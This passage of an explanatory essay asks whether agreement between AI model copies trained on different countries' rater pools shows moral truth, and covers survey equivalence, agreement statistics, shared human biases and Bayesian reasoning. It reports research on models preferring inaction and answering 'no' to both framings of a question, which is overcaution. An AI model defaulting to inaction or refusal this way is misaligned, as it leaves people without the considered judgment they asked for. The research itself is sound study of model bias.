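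The same study gives an example of a scale that fails at the first level, one meant to measure authoritarian ideas of democracy. Respondents in the World Values Survey say how essential it is to democracy that religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws, that the army takes over when the government is incompetent, and that people obey their rulers. Across 58 countries, the values of *b* varied widely and some changed sign, so the average of the three answers doesn't measure the same attitude in all of them. The statement about obedience is a likely cause, because someone who agrees with it may want a strongman or may only think that citizens should follow the laws of an elected government.

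A scale can also pass the first two levels and fail the third. In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) imagines two countries whose people approve of something equally and rate it from 1 to 4. If people in one country prefer extreme answers and people in the other prefer moderate ones, the averages will be close to 4 and 3, a gap of nearly a third of the scale with no difference of opinion. This problem affects training on choices between two responses less, but it returns when a researcher checks the trained copies against survey averages.

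Moral questionnaires have similar difficulties. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* tested a short form of the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 30 societies. The questionnaire seems to cover the same five areas of concern in WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies, but individual questions had different values of *b*, so scores are not strictly comparable between the two groups.

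### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Researchers disagree about whether the World Values Survey's main value scales need to pass these tests. In 2016 Alemán and Woods tested both axes of the cultural map and two newer scales by Welzel. They concluded that most were not comparable between countries, "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". One of the newer scales, emancipative values, combines twelve questions about personal autonomy, gender equality, people's say in public life, and the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Sokolov points out that Alemán and Woods tested it in only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by a single country each. But when Sokolov tested it in all ten zones, it failed even the configural level.

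Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that critics were applying the wrong standard. They argued that their scales describe societies, not personalities, so answers to different questions need not correlate among individuals. A cost-of-living index can likewise combine rent and bread even if their prices don't rise together. On this view, a scale is good if it correlates strongly with other things it ought to predict. They reported that their scales explained 60% to 80% of the variation between countries in matters such as economic development and institutional performance.

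Welzel and colleagues also argued, in *Non-invariance?* (2021), that tests fail largely because of the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. If almost everyone in a country gives the lowest possible answer to two questions, the answers vary too little to show much correlation, so the questions seem unrelated even if people there understand them exactly as Swedes do. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2023) that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong, and gave two examples in which ignoring a lack of equivalence substantially distorted the conclusions. Welzel's side defended its position in *Against the Mainstream*, and the dispute continues.

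The argument about arithmetic is a good reason not to assume that people misunderstand a question whenever a scale fails. The appeal to prediction is less useful for comparing raters' moral views. As Sokolov points out, individual mistakes average out in a large sample, but a bad translation or a national habit of choosing extreme answers affects everyone in a country and stays in the average. A scale could predict democracy well and still mismeasure how far apart Germans and Indians are on a moral question.

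The emancipative values scale's questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality did much better, passing a less strict, approximate version of the tests across all the countries in the survey. This is encouraging, because a test of AI models needs contested questions such as the one on homosexuality. But a single question can't be tested for equivalence. A company that asked its raters only about the daughter and her father would have to assume that Germans and Indians understood the question the same way. To check, it would need several questions about what adult children owe their parents.

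### Statistics that create agreement

Correlation is a common measure of how well models match people. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) asked 20 models how acceptable various acts are in a given country's culture, and compared the models' answers with real respondents' average answers. The correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones. The study tested whether models can predict what people in each country think, not whether the models' own verdicts match those views.

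A correlation, like the similarity score that Haslett and colleagues used, ignores any constant difference between two sets of ratings. If the German copy rated every act 3 points higher than the Indian copy, so that the daughter's refusal got a 7 out of 10 from one and a 4 from the other, the correlation would still be a perfect 1.

Mohammadi and colleagues found that models can correlate highly with survey answers and still make large errors. The three best models correlated at about 0.9 with the World Values Survey. But on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), their answers were off by an average of 0.41 for political violence and 0.37 for wife beating. Those errors equal about 1.8 and 1.7 points on the survey's own ten-point scale.

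Much of the correlation may also come from differences between topics. It covers all country-topic pairs together, and people nearly everywhere consider terrorism worse than divorce. A model that reflected this ranking but gave the same answers for every country could still have a high correlation. As for the gap between 0.82 and 0.61, models may have less information about non-Western countries, but correlations also fall when there is less variation to predict, as there would be if people in a region condemned most of the listed acts.

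The way a study treats missing answers can also distort a country's average. Mohammadi and colleagues counted missing answers as 0, the middle of the scale. If 80% of a country's respondents say that an act is never justifiable and the other 20% don't answer, the average becomes −0.8 instead of −1, although nobody expressed a milder view.

Measuring the distance between answers avoids the problem of constant differences, but it can make a model's moderate answers look like agreement. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' portrayals of many countries on six dimensions of culture and found that they clustered near the middle of nearly every dimension. Such a model's answers will be close to those of any country whose people hold moderate views, even if they reflect nothing specific to that country.

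With yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest measure is the percentage of questions on which two models agree. This percentage is inflated if most of the answers are the same. Suppose two copies judge 100 acts, and each calls 90 of them wrong:

| | Indian copy: wrong | Indian copy: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| German copy: wrong | 82 | 8 |
| German copy: acceptable | 8 | 2 |

The copies agree on 84 acts, which sounds impressive. But if each had picked its 90 wrong acts at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two judges, corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does:

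κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, only slightly better than chance. Each copy considers ten acts acceptable, but only two of those acts are on both lists.

The correction can make a large difference. Mohammadi and colleagues also had models judge whether one another's reasoning was valid. The judges approved about 80% of it on average, so they would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance. Their kappa was 0.67, using a version for more than two judges, which implies raw agreement of about 89%.

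Kappa can also be too low. If two copies judge 100 acts, call the same 98 wrong, and each excuse a different one of the remaining two, they agree 98% of the time, but kappa is about −0.01. It is best to report raw agreement and kappa together, and to choose contested questions so that the answers aren't nearly all the same. Kappa corrects only for how often each copy says "wrong", so it doesn't remove agreement that both copies inherited from the same base model.

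### Showing that two copies agree

A study can miss a large difference if its data are too few or too noisy, yet researchers often conclude that two things are the same because they found no statistically significant difference. Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating had a nonsignificant effect of 0.298 on the letters about tolerance of uncertainty. Rating two letters against each other instead of separately had a significant effect of only 0.076 on the letters about masculine and feminine values. Someone who looked only at significance would conclude that the smaller effect was real and the larger one wasn't there.

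An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equivalence. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then checks whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. Researchers usually do this by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference, which amounts to testing each direction at the 5% level. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the two copies count as equivalent.

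Suppose each copy rates how acceptable the daughter's refusal is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company sets a margin of 0.1. The German copy's average is 0.03 higher than the Indian copy's. The conclusion the company can draw from this difference depends on its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is.

| Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from 0? | Equivalent? |
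|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.13 to 0.19 | No | No |
| 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 | No | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Yes | Yes |

The company needs more data if the standard error is the largest one, because it has then shown neither that the copies differ nor that they are the same. With the smallest standard error, the copies do differ, but by too little to matter.

The company has to set the margin before it sees the results, since otherwise it could widen the margin until the copies passed. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance, as many social scientists do. The between-country standard deviation of 0.114 from their survey questions would be too generous a margin for some questions. If German and Indian raters differed by only 0.1, two copies that mirrored their raters perfectly would count as equivalent. A better margin would be a fraction of the gap between the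 two rater pools on each question. If the raters differ by 0.3, a margin of 0.1 requires the copies to differ by less than a third as much as their raters.

The standard error also has to include every relevant kind of noise. Asking a copy the same question a thousand times gives a precise average for that wording, but doesn't show how the answer would change with a different wording. Training can also add noise, since a second German copy trained on the same ratings in a different order might give a different verdict from the first. The company would therefore need to train several copies on each pool's ratings before it could attribute any difference or agreement to the raters rather than to a single training run.

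## Which moral errors might all rater pools share?

Suppose the company measures everything well and finds that its German and Indian copies agree. Their agreement could still come from a moral error that all the raters share, so it would help to know which errors people everywhere make. But to call a widespread judgment an error, we seem to need to know the moral truth, which is what the test was meant to help us find.

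We can identify some errors without knowing which moral view is correct. If a rater approves of a plan when it is described one way and rejects the same plan when it is worded differently, at least one of those answers is wrong. Other candidates are harder to judge. Caring more about one's family than about strangers is an error according to some moral views and a duty according to others, so finding it in every country wouldn't show that it is a bias.

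### Verdicts that change with the wording or the order

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave moral puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one puzzle, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A would save 200 for certain, and Program B has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. A puzzle about a nuclear accident had the same structure.

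In the first such puzzle they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the wording counted deaths, but only 32% did when it counted lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Because the researchers assigned the wordings at random, we can estimate that at least 47% of the philosophers would have answered differently if given the other wording.

An effect this large could decide what a model learns. By the formula for reward models, if raters chose as these philosophers did, the gamble would score about 1.3 higher than the alternative under one wording and about 0.75 lower under the other. If the company showed German and Indian raters the same wording, and both groups responded this way, the two copies would learn the same verdict. Both could have learned the opposite verdict if the company had used the other wording.

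The psychologist David Mandel objects that the two wordings may not be equivalent. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. It would then make sense to prefer the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing effects presumably know that the numbers are exact, yet the effect was no smaller among them. Participants' preferences also moved closer to an even split when they saw a second puzzle with the opposite wording, although Mandel's reading should have applied there too.

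The order of cases also mattered. Participants rated two versions of the trolley problem from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. People who saw the diverting case first rated diverting the trolley 3.2 on average, or slightly good, while people who had just read about pushing or dropping someone in front of it rated diverting 4.2, or slightly bad. When diverting came first, 24% of participants gave diverting and pushing the same rating, compared with 45% when it came second.

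The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally in one order and 56% did in the other. This counts against the defence that the pushing case teaches people something relevant about the diverting case, because philosophers who have known both cases for years should have little left to learn. The researchers also told half the participants to consider other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the effects of order and wording were no smaller.

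Such effects can spread to moral principles. An earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), found that the order of the cases influenced whether philosophers later agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. 62% of those who saw the diverting case first agreed, against 46% of the others. The later study didn't find this effect, so the evidence that order can change principles is weaker than the evidence that it changes verdicts on cases.

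In the later study, 98% of participants were American. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed the order effects in philosophers, but philosophers don't represent people in general. The evidence on wording comes from a wider range of people. In 2014 the first Many Labs project, in which psychologists repeated well-known experiments at many sites, tested the disease puzzle on 36 samples. Most were American, but they also included students in Brazil, Malaysia and Turkey. The effect of wording held up overall and differed little between American and other samples. That makes it a plausible shared error, at least among people with some higher education. The project didn't test the order of moral cases, so we know less about whether every pool would share that error.

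### Candidates that depend on the moral view

People often judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm that someone allows, which psychologists call omission bias. A classic example is a parent who refuses a vaccine because it might injure the child, even though the disease is more likely to do so.

Not everyone seems to have this tendency. In 2010 the psychologists Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser reported that rural Maya in Mexico, unlike participants in large-scale societies, did not judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions. They did judge harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, so they weren't simply confused by the stories. Even where people do prefer inaction, other considerations can override the preference, as they do for the large majority who would divert the trolley to save five people.

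Many philosophers also deny that judging harmful acts worse than harmful omissions is a bias. If allowing a death were as bad as causing one, spending money on a holiday instead of famine relief could be as bad as murder, and a surgeon might be right to kill one patient to provide organs for five. The word "bias" fits the vaccine case better, because the same child faces both risks and the parent's only aim is to protect that child.

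Insensitivity to numbers is easier to call a mistake, since few people believe that the two-hundredth victim matters less than the first. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. One reply is that people were stating how much they wanted to contribute to a cause, not how much each bird was worth. The philosopher John Taurek went further, arguing in 1977 that a group's larger size is not by itself a reason to save it over a smaller one.

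This tendency may also vary between cultures. Tehila Kogut, Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll found in 2015 that Western Israelis were more willing to help a single identified victim than a group with the same need, but Bedouin participants were not. People around the world strongly prefer to save more lives when they can compare the numbers directly, as in the Moral Machine's crash scenarios. But raters who compare two responses to one prompt usually see only one number of victims, so they could teach a model to ignore numbers even though they would save the larger group if they saw both.

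Partiality towards one's own group is more plausibly universal. Dolan (2026), in *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?*, describes a study in the *European Journal of Social Psychology* in which university students in 41 cultural groups sorted 30 beings and things into four rings according to how obliged they felt to care for each one's welfare. The order was similar in most places, especially in countries culturally close to the United States. Family and friends were at the top and violent criminals at the bottom.

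Whether this shared order is a mistake depends on the moral theory. A strict utilitarian holds that a stranger's suffering counts as much as a brother's. Others reply that a father who felt no more obliged to his own children than to anyone else's would be a bad father, and that promises and shared lives create real duties. The study also measured personal obligation, which can differ from how much someone thinks a being matters. A student can believe that every child's life has equal value and still think that parents should look after their own. But if people everywhere overrate family duties, both copies could give the verdict that the daughter must house her father, and recruiting raters from different countries would not correct the error.

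The students disagreed more about those furthest from them. They placed foreigners and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests in only 21 of the 41 groups. Individuals differ in the same way. In *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues analysed surveys of 7,443 students and of 640,178 people in nationally representative samples. At least 25% of participants valued nature over people outside their own group, and about 35% did the reverse. So a general neglect of the natural world can't be an error everyone shares, although many people may share it.

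For animals, the most consistent evidence is that people almost everywhere would save a human before a pet. Peter Singer and other critics of "speciesism" hold that it is wrong to discount a being's interests just because of its species. But even they can agree that the human should usually come first, because a human typically has more plans and relationships to lose. A better test for speciesism would compare equal pain in a pig and a person. Anyone who then favours the person may be showing the prejudice Singer condemns, or the loyalty to fellow humans that Bernard Williams defended.

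Models can share these preferences without learning them from any particular pool. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 broadly resembled people in favouring humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Such results need careful interpretation, because Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral choices.

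### Models that prefer inaction and the word "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on both kinds of error. In their first experiment, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

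The models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did. In problems about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. When it required only carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that helps others, the models chose it 99.25% of the time.

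The researchers found a second bias by reversing the questions. Someone who thinks it is wrong to leave a meeting to help a roommate should answer "no" to "Should I leave?" and "yes" to "Should I stay?" The models too often answered "no" to both. In dilemmas based on the Reddit forum about personal conflicts, this bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points across the four models, compared with 4.6 points in people. The researchers found both biases in the models again in an experiment with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, while people's answers stayed relatively stable.

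People disagree about whether a preference for inaction is an error, and many have that preference, so a model could have inherited it from its raters. Saying "no" to both versions of a question is an error on any moral view, but people rarely make it. Models can therefore agree on an error that their raters don't share, and hiring raters with better judgment might not remove it.

Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the base model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Post-training as a chatbot therefore seems to have produced the biases in this model. Perhaps raters prefer cautious responses, even when they would act themselves. But the comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show whether the ratings, the example answers or something else was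 responsible.

Other research gives pretraining a larger role. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a causal experiment to separate the possible sources of models' cognitive biases and concluded that pretraining creates them and later training modifies them. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026) likewise suggests that base models already have some wording biases and that post-training doesn't fully remove them. Many models there became more likely to say "yes" when a question invited agreement. These findings are compatible with the Llama result if post-training sometimes amplifies a slight tendency of the base model and sometimes adds a new one. In either case, copies that share a base model and a training method could share the bias regardless of who rates them.

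The preference for "no" extends beyond moral questions and beyond English. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned towards "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Braun had expected that they might agree too readily, as people often do in surveys. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

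### Do newer models still have these biases?

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested for omission bias with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver intervenes. A model that answers "no" to acting both times leaves the deer alive in one version and lets it die in the other, so it seems to prefer inaction whatever happens to the deer. Two "yes" answers show the opposite bias, and one of each shows a consistent preference about whether the deer lives.

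| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

The researchers tested 13 Chinese and American models, and all of them sometimes chose inaction both times. Larger versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen did so less often than smaller ones. But a low rate doesn't guarantee good judgment, since Gemini-2.0-Flash rarely chose inaction both times and often chose action both times.

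The bias was also strongest on the kind of question the test needs. Lee and colleagues had kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting verdicts when playing five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. On these, the eight models in their main experiment chose inaction both times in about 30% of cases on average, compared with 12% for the discarded scenarios. A model may default to inaction when a question is hard, and if two copies did so, their matching answers would not reflect any view about the dispute.

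These rates have two weaknesses as evidence of error. First, a person could defend both "no" answers about the deer by holding that one shouldn't order a killing but needn't stop a friend from carrying one out. Second, inaction was always the "no" answer, so some of what looks like omission bias may be a preference for answering "no".

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated biases that can affect a model's yes-or-no answer, including leanings towards the word "no", towards whichever option comes last, and towards affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 1.35 million trials, sometimes asking whether they approved of an action and sometimes whether they opposed it. Huang also varied the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

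With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the same action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". The word itself accounted for 70 of those points and its position for the other 21. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a gap of only 8 points, but with neutral labels it strongly favoured the affirmative verdict, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. It tended to approve when asked if it approved and to oppose when asked if it opposed.

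All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had some bias of this kind, and neither newer nor larger models were consistently better. The biases differed too much between models to come from a single habit shared by all humans. They were largest where a model was nearly undecided, so contested questions are again the most vulnerable.

Reasoning reduces some of these biases, but its effect depends on the instructions. It cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's 91-point gap by 70 points, while some of the other models kept part of their bias. Lee and colleagues found that asking Gemma-3-12B to think step by step lowered double inaction from 55.0% to 9.6% but raised double action from 0.9% to 23.4%. Asking it for a tentative answer and then an argument against that answer raised double inaction to 81.2%.

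Letting models answer in their own words works better. When Huang did this and had two other models classify the answers, the classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time and never assigned opposite verdicts to an answer that both labeled a clear decision. The company could therefore avoid most of these errors when it questions its copies, or provoke them as controls. But free-form answers can't correct errors the copies learned in training.

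### Slavery

Reversing a question won't expose a moral error that people hold consistently. Slavery is the clearest historical example. In 1500 it was legal in Lisbon, Istanbul, Seoul and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Tenochtitlan had developed without contact with the other three, so shared texts can't explain why all four accepted slavery. Aristotle had argued that some people are slaves by nature, and Hammurabi's laws in Babylon had prescribed death for anyone who sheltered a runaway slave.

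Suppose a company had recruited free householders in those four cities to rate a model's answers. They would have disagreed about the gods, marriage and government, but most would probably have accepted that one person may own another. Copies of the model, each trained on one city's ratings, would have agreed on this too. Because the raters agreed, the company would have considered the question uncontested and left it out of the test.

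Calling slavery an error relies on a moral judgment, but almost every moral view that people now defend condemns it, so we need not first settle the disputes about omissions or animals. We also need not settle whether its decline was a moral discovery. Past and present opinion on slavery conflict, so either past pools from very different cultures were wrong together or today's pools are wrong together.

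But the agreement was never complete. Aristotle reports that some people considered slavery unjust because it rested on force, and enslaved people would surely have given different ratings from their owners. A company that also recruited enslaved people would have found disagreement about slavery within a single city. Whom a company asks within each society can therefore matter more than how many societies it covers. Even the widest recruitment today would leave out animals and people not yet born, so if every present-day pool undervalues their interests, none of the raters will be among those harmed.

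## How much is agreement between rater pools worth as evidence?

Agreement supports an explanation only if that explanation made the agreement more probable than its rivals did. To update the probability of each explanation, Bayes' rule multiplies its probability before the result by the probability of the result under that explanation, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Nobody has measured these probabilities for moral verdicts, so any numbers are illustrations, but they still show which assumptions matter most.

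### Five models that agree

Suppose a company trains five copies of a model, each on ratings from a different country, and all five give the verdict V, that the daughter may not refuse to house her father. Three explanations are equally probable before the verdicts are known. The first is that V is correct and the copies track the truth imperfectly, so each gives V with probability 0.8. The second is that they answer at random, so the probability is 0.5. The third is that they share a bias towards V, so the probability is 0.95. Under each explanation, the copies answer independently.

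| Explanation | Probability before | One copy gives V | All five give V | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.328 | 0.29 |
| Random answers | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| Shared bias | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.68 |

The agreement nearly rules out random answers, but it also makes tracking slightly less probable, because the agreement was more likely under a shared bias than under tracking. If five more copies also give V, the probability of tracking falls to 0.15 and that of shared bias rises to 0.85. If instead only four of the original five copies gave V, the probability of tracking would rise to 0.53 and that of shared bias would fall to 0.26, because under a bias that strong, a copy rarely gives any other verdict.

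Other numbers give other results.

| Change to the example | Tracking | Random answers | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| A biased copy gives V with probability 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| A biased copy gives V with probability 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| A tracking copy gives V with probability 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Shared bias starts at 0.10 and the others at 0.45 each | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

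With equal starting probabilities, agreement raises the probability of tracking if a biased copy would give V less than about 91% of the time. It makes tracking the most probable explanation only if that figure is below 80%. So the value of the agreement depends heavily on how strongly we expected a bias towards V. Such a bias is easy to expect, because people nearly everywhere put family first. Agreement would have raised the probability of tracking more if all five copies had said that the daughter owes a needy stranger as much as she owes her father, because no familiar human bias would lead us to expect that verdict. Even then, the copies could have agreed because of a shared source, such as the same post-training.

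Mirroring is easier to test. Suppose most raters accept V in three of the countries and reject it in the other two, and a mirroring copy gives its own pool's answer 90% of the time. The probability that all five copies give V would then be 0.9³ × 0.1², or about 0.007, which is about 1/45 of the probability under tracking. If most raters in all five countries accepted V, the probability under mirroring would be 0.59, nearly twice the probability under tracking.

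### Ten pools can count as two

These calculations treat the five verdicts as separate pieces of evidence. If the pools tend to make the same mistakes, five verdicts are worth fewer than five. Survey statisticians use a formula for this:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where *n* is the number of pools and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. It comes from the variance of an average. The average of *n* independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, as it would be with fewer independent measurements.

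Ten pools with *r* = 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent pools. A hundred count as 1.98, and no number of pools can count as more than 1/*r*, which here is 2. Three uncorrelated pools would be better evidence than any number of pools with this correlation. In the Bayesian example, ten independent verdicts for V would favour tracking over random answers by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 to 1. With an effective number of 1.8, the ratio is only about 2.4 to 1, though this figure is rough because the formula is for averages.

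The relevant correlation is between the pools' errors. Two pools that always judged correctly would agree on every question without sharing any mistakes. To measure the correlation between errors, the company would need to know the right answers. How similar the pools' opinions are, or how closely their cultures are related, is only a proxy for it.

Anthropologists met this difficulty in the nineteenth century. When Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies in 1888, Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent, since some societies might have copied a custom from others or inherited it from the same ancestors. Researchers now call this Galton's problem, and it applies to nations too. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) mentions Tonga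 and Tuvalu, which are more than 1,500 kilometres apart but share customs inherited from one Polynesian population. Claessens also gives the example of the United Kingdom and New Zealand, which are similar because of British colonialism.

Claessens and colleagues used the family tree of the world's languages as a guide to shared cultural ancestry. Ancestry accounted for about 50% of the variation between nations in traditional versus secular values and about 80% in survival versus self-expression values, the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. They then simulated data for 236 nations in which two characteristics had no causal connection. An ordinary analysis should find a false connection in about 5% of such datasets, but it found one in 36% when both characteristics were strongly tied to cultural ancestry and in up to 77% when both were strongly tied to location. They also reanalysed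 12 published correlations. After they controlled for geography and language, six were compatible with no association.

Those results concern correlations between national characteristics, but anyone counting countries that agree has the same problem. A company that recruits raters in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand has four pools, but together they may provide little more independent evidence than one. How closely two languages are related is a rough guide to how similar their speakers' views are, though. Hindi is related to German and not to Kannada, the main language of the Indian state of Karnataka, but few people would expect Hindi speakers' views on ageing parents to be closer to Germans' than to Kannada speakers'. Claessens and colleagues also point out that modern connections, such as travel and social media, can make nations less independent of each other in ways that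 ancestry and distance don't capture.

Answers to different questions, like the judgments of different rater pools, may not be independent. *Parasites and politics* (2018) notes that many cultural traits vary together. If people who accept one family duty usually accept the others, agreement on ten questions about family duties may provide little more evidence than agreement on one or two.

Automatically discounting every similarity between pools would be a mistake. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) warns against a single remedy for dependence between nations, which can arise in different ways. Its simulations show that controlling for dependence by default can remove a bias or improve precision, but can also do nothing, reduce precision or introduce a new bias. Researchers therefore first need an account of what caused the similarity.

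Sweden banned parents from hitting their children in 1979, and Norway followed in 1987. If Norwegians turned against the practice because of what they saw in their own families, their opinion is a second piece of evidence. If they simply adopted the Swedish view, their opinion only repeats it. If they examined the Swedish arguments and would have rejected bad ones, the value of their opinion as evidence is somewhere in between. Survey answers from the two countries could look the same in all three cases.

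### Crowds that are wrong together

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 makes agreement look like much stronger evidence than this. It concerns voters choosing between a right and a wrong answer, each more likely than not to be right and each independent of the others. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101. The theorem would apply to rater pools if they met the same conditions.

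But keeping voters apart doesn't make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that can affect people who never meet, including shared evidence, language, concepts, noise and heat. These usually make errors more likely to coincide. Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, distinguishes common causes that are related to the right answer from those that aren't. Raters in Germany and India may know how lonely old people can be, which is relevant to the daughter's duty. They may also have read the same question, whose wording made the father sound pitiful, which is not relevant to her duty.

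One repair is to hold the common causes fixed. Among questions with the same evidence, wording and background assumptions, voters' remaining errors may well be independent. But some combinations of common causes are misleading, and then each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The theorem requires both independence and competence, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realistic decisions almost never meet both conditions at once.

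Suppose each rater pool answers 70% of moral questions with 80% accuracy. The pools share a bias on the other 30%, and each gets only 20% of those right. Overall, each pool is right 62% of the time. If the pools' errors were independent at that rate, a unanimous verdict from five pools would be right 92% of the time. In fact it would be right only 70% of the time, and a unanimous verdict from fifty pools would do no better, because the pools are as likely to agree on the wrong answer to a question where they share the bias as on the right answer to any other question.

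The encyclopedia defends the claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but rejects the stronger claim that huge crowds are infallible. In the example, a unanimous verdict from several pools is better evidence than a verdict from one, but the improvement soon stops because extra pools can cancel out only the errors that differ between them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four kinds of independence and show that the one that applies depends on the causal network through which people interact and form their opinions. The company would therefore need to find out what its raters have read, been taught and discussed, as well as where they live.

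### Does variety always help?

If rater pools are partly dependent, the natural response is to make them as varied as possible. Philosophers of science have long held that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of evidence of one kind. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann challenged this in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, using a model in which reliable sources report the truth and unreliable ones answer by chance.

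Suppose each rater pool has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable pool endorses V 10% of the time whether or not V is correct. The company can consult two pools, or two separate panels from one pool. With two pools, each has a probability of endorsing V of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 if V is correct and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if it isn't. Each endorsement therefore favours V by 3.5 to 1, and two together favour it by 12.25 to 1.

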